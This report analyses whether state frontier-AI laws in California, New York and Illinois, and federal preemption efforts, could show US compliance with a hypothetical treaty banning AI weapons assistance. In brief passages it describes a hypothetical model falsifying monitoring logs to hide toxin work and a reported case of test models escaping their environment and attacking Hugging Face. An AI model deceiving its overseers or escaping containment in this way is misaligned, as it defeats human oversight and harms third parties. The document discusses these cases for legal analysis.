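# State and Regional AI Laws as Evidence That a Country Is Keeping a Treaty

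## Who answers for a treaty when states or regions make the law

State and regional AI laws are rules on artificial intelligence that one part of a country enacts for itself, while the national government legislates differently or not at all. They bear on treaties because a country that joins a treaty usually has to show the other parties that it keeps its promises, and it ordinarily does this by pointing to a law. In a unitary country, a single parliament makes that law. A federal country divides the power to legislate between a central government and its constituent units, which are states, provinces, cantons or regions. The implementing law, which carries out a treaty duty domestically, may then come from a legislature that had no part in making the treaty.

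Both the United States and the European Union divide responsibility for AI regulation between levels of government. Several US states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a compute threshold (usually 10^26 operations). Federal law could displace these state laws, which is known as preemption. In the European Union, a single AI Act applies in all 27 member states, but enforcement is split. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on AI systems. If countries agreed to stop AI from helping people build weapons of mass destruction, they would have to settle whether the United States could offer a few states' statutes as proof that it complies, and whether an EU member state could rely on the AI Office.

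### The whole country answers

International law has firm rules on who is responsible for keeping a treaty. The basic ones are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. However, much of the convention restates customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty database entry, describes the whole convention as a codification of binding custom. This somewhat overstates the status of some articles, but few lawyers dispute the rule on internal law.

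Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as reproduced by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. A federal government therefore cannot answer a complaint by explaining that its constitution leaves the subject to the provinces. The only exception Article 27 makes is for Article 46, which concerns the power to conclude treaties. That exception may help a country whose government plainly had no authority to sign, but not one whose government had that authority and then found that it could not legislate.

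Under Article 29, a treaty is "binding upon each party in respect of its entire territory" unless the parties intended otherwise. Some treaties contain a federal clause, which adjusts a federal country's duties where its states or regions hold the power to legislate. Without such a clause or some other sign of a different intention, a country with good rules in only half its provinces must still meet its treaty duties in the other half.

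A third rule determines whose acts count as the country's own. It comes from the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles drafted by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. The General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001 without turning them into a treaty, but lawyers generally regard nearly all of them as customary international law. Under Article 4, the conduct of any organ of a country counts as the country's conduct, whether the organ legislates, governs or judges, and whether it belongs to the central government or to a territorial unit, so a provincial regulator's failure to follow a treaty duty is the country's failure.

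Article 4 covers a country's organs, and a private AI company is not one. If a company's model helps a customer culture a pathogen, the company's conduct does not count as the country's conduct merely because the company has its offices there. The country is in breach if its own organs failed to do what the treaty required, for instance by never passing the prohibition or never inspecting the company. A disaster alone therefore does not prove a breach. A country can also be in breach when nobody has misused anything, if it missed a treaty deadline for enacting a prohibition.

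The attribution rule can also work in a country's favour. If a country is responsible for the failures of its states or regions, there is no obvious reason not to credit it with their laws too. Treaties commonly let each party choose how to carry out its duties, so unless the text requires a national statute, a provincial one can in principle fulfil them. A state AI law can therefore count as evidence of compliance, though how much it proves is a separate question.

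The European Union fits this scheme only partly because it is not a country. A member state that joined such a treaty would still answer for meeting its own obligations, even if it had handed supervision of AI models to the Commission. The Union might also join and take on duties of its own.

### Bound, but without proof

Suppose a treaty requires a ban on the sale of a certain toxin. If a province passes the ban and enforces it well but sends no records to the central government, the country is keeping its treaty but cannot prove it. If the province refuses to pass the ban and the constitution gives the central government no way to compel it, the country is breaking its treaty and can do little more than ask the province to comply. The United States has come close to this second position over consular rights. Emery's *Treaty Solutions from the Land Down Under* recounts that federal letters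 asking governors to respect international court orders met with mixed responses.

As a matter of legal responsibility, the treaty binds the country in both cases, but only the second province puts it in breach. A treaty partner has restrained its own companies in return for a promise, and it wants grounds for believing that the restraint is mutual. The treaty body (the organisation, committee or conference of parties that receives reports and judges compliance) needs the same grounds. A rule that makes the country liable for any breach does little to help either of them tell whether one has occurred.

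Some governments try to narrow their responsibility by attaching a federalism reservation when they join a treaty. This is a statement that limits the country's duties to fit its internal division of powers. Emery discusses the reservations that the United States attached to three human rights treaties, on torture, racial discrimination, and civil and political rights. In them, the United States promises that the federal government will implement each treaty "to the extent that it exercises jurisdiction" over the subject, and that state and local governments will do the rest. The Senate also declared the treaties non-self-executing, which means that US courts will not enforce them until a statute carries them out.

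On Emery's reading, the federal government has apparently waived responsibility for whatever falls to the states, which may itself violate international law. He cites M. Cherif Bassiouni, a law professor who argued that such open-ended reservations are incompatible with good faith. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, also law professors, defended them as lawful. A third camp considers them pointless, arguing that the federal government already has jurisdiction over everything in a treaty. The disagreement is about whether the wording reduces the country's obligations or only says which level of government will carry them out. If it only assigns the obligations, Article 27 applies in full. Other countries tend to suspect that it reduces them. Emery notes that negotiators generally dislike such reservations, which they see as attempts by federal countries to take on lighter obligations than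 everyone else.

A legally valid reservation would give a partner worried about weapons fewer grounds for complaint and no more information about what happens in the states. Emery's remedy addresses that practical problem more directly. He proposes that the United States borrow from Australia, where the states can consult with the national government before it ratifies a treaty that affects them. States that have been consulted may be more likely to cooperate later, although consultation does not oblige them to.

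### A weapons-assistance ban in three duties

What a country must prove depends on what it promised. A treaty that obliged its parties to stop AI systems from helping people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks would probably contain three duties.

One duty would require each party to make it an offence, with serious punishment, to use an AI system to obtain this kind of help or to knowingly supply it. Because this duty concerns what people do, the law would have to apply throughout the country.

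Another is to supervise developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that ends in a treaty proposal, recommends rigorous oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. A weapons-assistance ban might require less, but any version would need a public authority with the power to inspect the companies that train the most capable models. Those companies may be few and located close together.

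The last duty is to report. Each party would tell the treaty body which laws it has, how it enforces them and what its supervisors have found. A country that cannot collect these facts from its states or regions will breach this duty, even if those governments are doing everything else correctly.

No such treaty appears to be in force or under negotiation as of November 2026. The closest current process concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. UN-backed talks on these weapons in Geneva ended that month with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A proposal by seven countries to open negotiations on a rule book failed. Governments also disagree about which dangers of AI deserve attention,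 with a marked split between developed and developing countries, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation.

The United States and China have their own government talks on AI safety, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts among the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. It lists verification among the concerns that could disrupt them. The talks are still some way from a treaty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises the two governments against bargaining and recommends that they exchange information and research first, with red lines to follow "eventually" if trust improves. Any application of the three duties to a real country is therefore hypothetical.

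### Five questions about a subnational law

Suppose a federal country did join a weapons-assistance ban and offered the law of one of its units as proof. A sensible treaty partner would ask:

1. Does the law cover the whole territory and every relevant developer?
2. Does its content match the treaty duty?
3. Can anyone repeal or displace it?
4. Does anyone enforce it?
5. Can the central government obtain the information and pass it on?

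Coverage has two parts. An offence has to apply wherever a person might commit it, and supervision has to reach the developers. Whether supervision reaches them depends largely on how the legislature defined the companies it covers. If a statute applies only to companies headquartered in the state or region, a company can escape it by moving its headquarters. A statute that applies to any company offering models to residents reaches much further, but it is easier to challenge in court as an attempt to govern other states or regions.

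The treaty and the state or regional law have to be compared clause by clause. A law that makes developers publish a safety plan is useful to a supervisor, but it doesn't make it an offence to help someone make a nerve agent. Thresholds can also differ. If the treaty applied from 10^25 training operations and the state or regional law from 10^26, every model between the two would go unsupervised, even with perfect enforcement.

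Any legislature, including a national parliament, can repeal its own statutes, so some risk of repeal is normal. A state or region can repeal its law for local reasons, and the central government may also be able to override it. Either way, the treaty still binds the country. A treaty partner would want to know who holds each of these powers and whether anyone is trying to use them.

Enforcement is hard to judge from a lack of prosecutions, which might mean that nobody broke the law or that nobody checked. Attempts to build weapons of mass destruction are rare, so a long record without prosecutions would be expected in either case. Routine activity would be better evidence, such as audits completed, inquiries opened, staff hired, and fines collected for late paperwork.

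Even a well-enforced state or regional law is poor evidence that a country is keeping a treaty if the results stay with the state or regional regulator. Developers may have given that regulator their reports in confidence, so the central government needs a legal right to see them and a further right to send them abroad. The reports will contain trade secrets and dangerous information, such as a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, so the treaty body needs a summary it can trust without reading the original.

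### Four units, two laws

An invented federation illustrates the coverage problem. It has 40 million people in four units: North (4 million), East (6 million), South (12 million) and West (18 million). All five of its frontier developers have their offices and data centres in North. The federal government has not legislated, but North and East have each enacted the same law, which creates the offence and sets up a supervisor for developers based in that unit.

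A treaty partner who counts the units that have passed the law will conclude that the federation is halfway to compliance. The table compares that count with what the law would cover, for North and East and for three other sets of units that might have passed it.

| Units with the law | Share of units | Developers under supervision | People subject to the offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and East | 50% | 5 of 5 | 25% |
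| South and West | 50% | 0 of 5 | 75% |
| North only | 25% | 5 of 5 | 10% |
| East, South and West | 75% | 0 of 5 | 90% |

When North and East legislate, the count of 50% understates supervision, which is complete, and overstates the reach of the prohibition, which misses three people in four. The count is also 50% when South and West legislate, but then no developer is supervised and the prohibition covers three people in four. Even if East joins South and West, every developer remains unsupervised, while North can achieve full supervision by itself. None of these four combinations satisfies the duty to prohibit, because under Article 29 the federation owes that duty across its entire territory.

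Counting units also doesn't show which law's repeal would matter most. Repeal in either East or North would cut the number from two to one, but repeal in East would affect no developer, while repeal in North would end supervision altogether. The federation's whole case on that duty therefore depends on North's legislature, which a tenth of the federation's people elect. Even without a repeal, a developer could weaken the case by moving its offices and computers to South.

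The zeros in the table depend on the wording of the law. If West had written its statute to cover any company that offers a model to its residents, and the courts had upheld it, West could supervise all five developers even though none is based there. A treaty partner would have to read the law's definitions before filling in the column.

Finally, suppose that North's supervisor is excellent. It audits all five developers every year and finds two serious faults, which the companies correct. North's confidentiality rules forbid the supervisor to share the audits, and no federal statute overrides those rules. In its annual report to the treaty body, the federal government can therefore include only the text of North's law and a letter from the supervisor saying that there are no outstanding problems.

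## US state frontier-AI laws: what they could prove

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier developers. If the United States joined a weapons-assistance ban, these would be the obvious state laws to attach to its first report.

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024 and then convened experts to advise on policy, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed. That bill, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and then rewrote it to be closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for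 Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers.

The three laws share most of their definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. All three set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.

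The definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons and cyberattacks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

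The table shows the main differences. The New York entries follow the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). Most of the Illinois entries follow the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) gives the same penalties and audit date for the signed Act.

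| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
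| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| First summary of incidents due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

### A published plan is not a prohibition

None of these laws creates the offence that a weapons-assistance ban would require. They regulate what developers write, publish and report. SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, but lets the company choose those thresholds. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summed up the requirement in Fortune (2026) as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

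The plan becomes binding once the company publishes it. If a company promises in its plan that its models will refuse to help enhance pathogens, then releases a model without that safeguard, California's attorney general can sue. But the company can weaken the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A treaty partner could therefore cite SB 53 as proof that large developers have safety plans and must follow them, but not as proof that the plans forbid everything the treaty forbids.

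The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a wider gap for cyberattacks, because it covers them only when no human is overseeing the model. If a hacker directs a model through a break-in and checks each step, the attack falls outside the definition, even though a weapons-assistance ban would prohibit this kind of help. The weapons part of the definition applies whether or not a human is overseeing the model, but it still requires a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and it excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

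The United States would have to rely mostly on federal criminal law to show that it meets the duty to prohibit. That law already punishes people who make biological or chemical weapons or break into computers, and it applies in all 50 states. The United States would probably cite those offences first and use the state laws as evidence that somebody supervises the developers.

The laws provide little supervision. None of them gives a state agency the power to inspect a model or block its release on safety grounds. Illinois comes closest to independent checking because it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. This is an audit of the company's procedures, so an auditor could approve them without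 testing whether the model will explain how to culture anthrax.

California added two laws on auditing in September 2026. *SB 813* (2026), whose enacted text GovBuddy reproduces, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk, but no developer has to hire one. AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The laws may make a voluntary audit more credible, but they don't ensure that there will be one to show a treaty body.

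### How one state reaches most of the developers

Most of the leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in California, but SB 53 has no clause limiting it to companies based there. It defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a large enough model, so a Texas company that sells a frontier model to Californians would have difficulty arguing that the law does not apply to it. New York's law is more explicit and covers models developed, deployed or operated in whole or in part in New York.

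The Constitution loosely limits a state's power to regulate conduct in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. That case was about sales within California, but SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, so the precedent would help California less against a developer that trained and used a model entirely outside the state.

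Some developers escape the laws or get off lightly:

- Developers whose models stay below 10^26 operations have no duties under these rules, however capable the models are. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that such models might pose catastrophic risks in future.
- Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.
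- A foreign company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download may have no office or assets in the United States, which makes a civil penalty hard to collect.
- The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and SB 53 gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.
- New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, as well as its public computing consortium, Empire AI.

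The federal exclusion would matter most to a treaty partner, because a foreign government may worry at least as much about the US military's use of AI as about a private customer's.

Because California's law reaches so far, the national evidence depends heavily on one legislature. State bills can easily fail, as Utah's HB 286 did in 2026. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, and the White House lobbied against it. Its failure made little immediate difference to coverage because California law already required the same developers to publish their plans. But if California's bill had also failed, no state law of this kind would have been in force during 2026.

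A later California legislature could repeal SB 53, and it may well change whom the law covers. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold. Congress could also preempt the whole law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### An incident report on its way to a treaty body

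Suppose a California developer discovers that a model its engineers use internally has been falsifying monitoring logs to hide work on a toxin. Even if nobody has been hurt, the developer probably has to report it under the state's SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

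The developer has until 16 March to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs a confidential reporting portal described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The report to Cal OES can be short but must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

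Cal OES must review the report but does not have to release it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. The incident would next appear in the annual summary due to the legislature and the governor in January 2028. Cal OES combines and anonymises the incidents in that summary and leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

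Cal OES or the attorney general may also send the full report to the federal government, but neither has to, and both must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sending it. SB 53 also allows them to send reports to the legislature, the governor and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or international organisations.

This permission covers incident and whistleblower reports. It does not cover the regular summaries of risk from internal use, which Cal OES must restrict to staff who need them. A treaty body might find those summaries more useful than incident reports, since developers have to file them even when nothing has gone wrong. In New York, the responsible office may share both the summaries and incident reports with "other governmental entities".

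A weapons-assistance ban could oblige the federal government to forward such a report to the treaty body, although nothing does so today. Even then, if Cal OES did not share the report, federal officials would have to persuade California to hand it over or get the information from the developer. Congress could order developers to report directly to the federal government. Its power to order Cal OES to do so is less certain, given the constitutional rule against commandeering state officials. Federal officials would also need legal authority to send the report abroad, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose confidential business information without authorization.

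Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standards instead. If it breaks them, it also breaks California law, so even non-binding federal guidance could become enforceable against a developer that chose to follow it.

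This would give the federal government the report from the start, although California might no longer receive one. New York has a similar provision but requires the developer to send a copy to the state's own office at the same time. New York's version is better for treaty reporting because both governments would have the same document, and either could notice if the other's account left something out.

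In Illinois, the auditor can see unredacted material, but the engrossed bill lets the developer redact the audit report before the state receives it, on grounds that include public safety and national security. Details about weapons are among the most likely to be removed. State officials might then know that the auditor had approved the company's procedures, but not what the auditor had read about pathogens.

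### Enforcement since January 2026

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not say whether it was investigating.

A more serious case followed in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the testing. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

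The definitions largely explain why. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The harm also fell far short of a catastrophe. Deception of the developer can count without any injury, but Snow's answer implies that Cal OES did not think this provision applied. The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it, and the company has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

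AI models carried out a real cyberattack on another company, and California's reporting system did not require a report. This weakens the case for using SB 53 as treaty evidence, because a treaty partner who read only the state's incident summaries could miss the kind of event the treaty was meant to prevent.

California's general enforcement powers have produced more evidence. The attorney general announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department referred to compliance with "California laws" and did not name SB 53. The subpoena is good evidence that the state can and does question a frontier developer, even if the case ends without a penalty.

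California appears to have announced no penalties under SB 53 as of November 2026, and its first incident summary is not due until January 2027. The New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect, so for now a US report could describe one operating state system and two that exist mainly as legal text.

### Could California report abroad by itself?

The Constitution would make it difficult for California to send reports directly to the treaty body if Washington were slow to forward them. Article I, Section 10 forbids states to enter into treaties and requires the consent of Congress for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power, so California could not join a weapons-assistance ban as a party.

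The courts have not applied the consent requirement to every arrangement. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a dispute between two states, the Supreme Court suggested that the requirement covers only agreements that increase state power at the expense of federal supremacy. In 2020 a federal district court rejected the first Trump administration's challenge to an agreement linking California's carbon market with Quebec's, holding that it was neither a forbidden treaty nor a compact that needed consent. One district court's ruling is limited authority, but it suggests that a modest exchange of information might survive a challenge. If California mailed a report without promising anything in return, there might be no agreement to challenge.

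Federal foreign policy is the bigger obstacle. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies' purchases from companies doing business with Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and given the president discretion over them. The state's stricter rules undercut that discretion, so federal law displaced them.

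*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to an AI reporting law because it concerned disclosure. California had required insurers operating in the state to publish details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. The president had made agreements with European governments that favoured a voluntary claims process. No federal statute banned California's law, but the Court struck it down by five votes to four because it conflicted with the president's foreign policy.

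For a weapons-assistance ban, *Garamendi* suggests that California would have a weak legal case for sending the treaty body more information than the president had decided to share. Its case would be stronger if there were no federal policy on the question. New York's law permits sharing reports with "other governmental entities", but this does not settle whether the state may send them to a treaty body, since a state statute cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids.

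California could more safely publish its annual summary for the treaty body to read. The summary would be anonymous and might omit the most important details, but the treaty body would not have to wait for the federal government to send it. Sharing anything more detailed would probably require Congress to authorise the state to do so, or federal officials to agree to send it themselves.

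## Federal preemption: evidence that can be withdrawn

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois could support a US treaty report only as long as Congress leaves them in place. Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, a state can no longer enforce a rule once federal law displaces it.

In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not legislate on a subject. Conflict preemption needs no such clause. A court finds that a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, as the Massachusetts law on Burma did in *Crosby*. In field preemption, Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that a court infers it left no room for state rules, even ones that agree with federal law.

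Express preemption is the easiest kind for a treaty partner to follow, since the partner can read the clause, but courts still have to decide how much it covers. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat. The ban applied to sales, but in effect it regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which a federal statute barred states from doing. California's later ban on pork from tightly confined pigs survived in *Ross*, where the challengers had no such statute to rely on.

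The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can tell the Justice Department to sue a state or tell an agency to use powers Congress has already given it, but it cannot cancel a state law by itself. The main exception concerns foreign affairs, where the president's agreements with other governments displaced California's insurance law in *Garamendi*.

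People who disagree about preemption agree that the president lacks the authority for broad preemption of state laws. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) approves of the administration's turn to Congress, which it calls the only branch with that authority.

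### Orders, lawsuits and drafts

Congress had its first chance to preempt state AI laws in the summer of 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast, a state whose AI rules counted as "onerous" would also lose the part of its federal broadband funding not needed for building networks. The funding condition doesn't override any state law, but it gives a state a reason to repeal one. The order set several agencies a deadline of 11 March 2026, and according to Jung only the Justice Department met it. By late June the Commerce Department had still not published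 its list of onerous laws, and the delay also held up a planned federal disclosure standard at the Federal Communications Commission.

In a legislative framework published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It had already put direct pressure on Utah's legislature in February, when it wrote to the Senate majority leader that HB 286, the state's frontier-AI bill, was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

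Colorado's AI Act became the main test of the lawsuits. It dealt with algorithmic bias rather than weapons, so a treaty body would have had little use for it, but the episode shows how quickly a state law can stop operating. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, and the same day Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. Jung adds that the court blocked enforcement three days later and counts this as the task force's first win, while Broadband Breakfast reports that the legislature rewrote the Act before any court ruled on the suits. Both accounts can be right if the court's order only gave effect to the pause. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices.

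In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would place federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and preempt others, such as California's rule on publishing summaries of training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between these two groups of laws.

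The draft's preemption wording worried supporters of its federal duties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He expects courts to judge a state law by what it does rather than by its label, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat*. On that reading, the draft would also preempt a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly some laws on chatbots used by children.

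On 1 July, nearly four months late, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, by a vote of two to none. Under the proposal, federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado had already replaced in May, to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. An agency can sometimes displace state law through a binding regulation if Congress has given it that power, but a policy statement is not normally binding. The statement was also supposed to be based on the FTC's power over deceptive practices, and it is hard to see how California's requirement that companies publish a safety plan forces them to deceive anyone.

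### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their draft and introduced it on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) would forbid states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the provision's targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate people who use or deploy AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

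California might argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they predate the federal Act. The ban on enforcing such rules as well as adopting them weighs against that argument, as does the sponsors' summary, but courts could take years to settle the question.

A less visible problem is that the bill would preempt state rules for more developers than it would regulate. The federal duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text of 22 July, defines the developers whom states may not regulate as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If California decided that a model below that threshold could help someone make a pathogen, it could not require the developer to report the risk, and the developer would have no duty under the federal rules either. The Under Secretary of Commerce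 for AI Security, a new official who would run the federal system, could raise the threshold but not lower it.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted the committee to take up the bill that month and, after the Hugging Face attack, to add language on containing AI systems.

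On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, under which state laws that protect the public more than the federal Act would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text is still unpublished. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte has not endorsed the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

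As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have voted on the FRONTIER Act, and no court appears to have struck down a state frontier-AI law. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, which makes a federal floor more likely to pass the House than a ceiling. But they will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. At a debate on 1 December, neither Butler nor Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, expected a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session.

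### One standard or fifty legislatures

Industry's argument for a national standard starts with the cost of complying with differing state laws. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same audience that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses might withdraw from the states where compliance is hardest. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the three frontier laws, which share most of their definitions and apply to a handful of large companies.

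Bullock makes a case for federal law that matters more to a treaty. Some catastrophic risks are national security problems, and he argues that only the federal government has the staff, expertise and legal powers to deal with them. Illinois will require audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, whom the developers choose and pay. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that Bullock calls "barebones", and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

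Federal capacity, however, is still mostly planned rather than in place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that would have run the system under the June draft, has an annual budget of $15 million, while the draft would have authorised $100 million.

The case for state power is largely that states act faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws, while Congress has passed none. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the freeze on state laws proposed in the June draft. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that the tech industry would use the draft's preemption clause in court against other state laws. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires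 Critical Changes* that the bill would permanently constrain the states.

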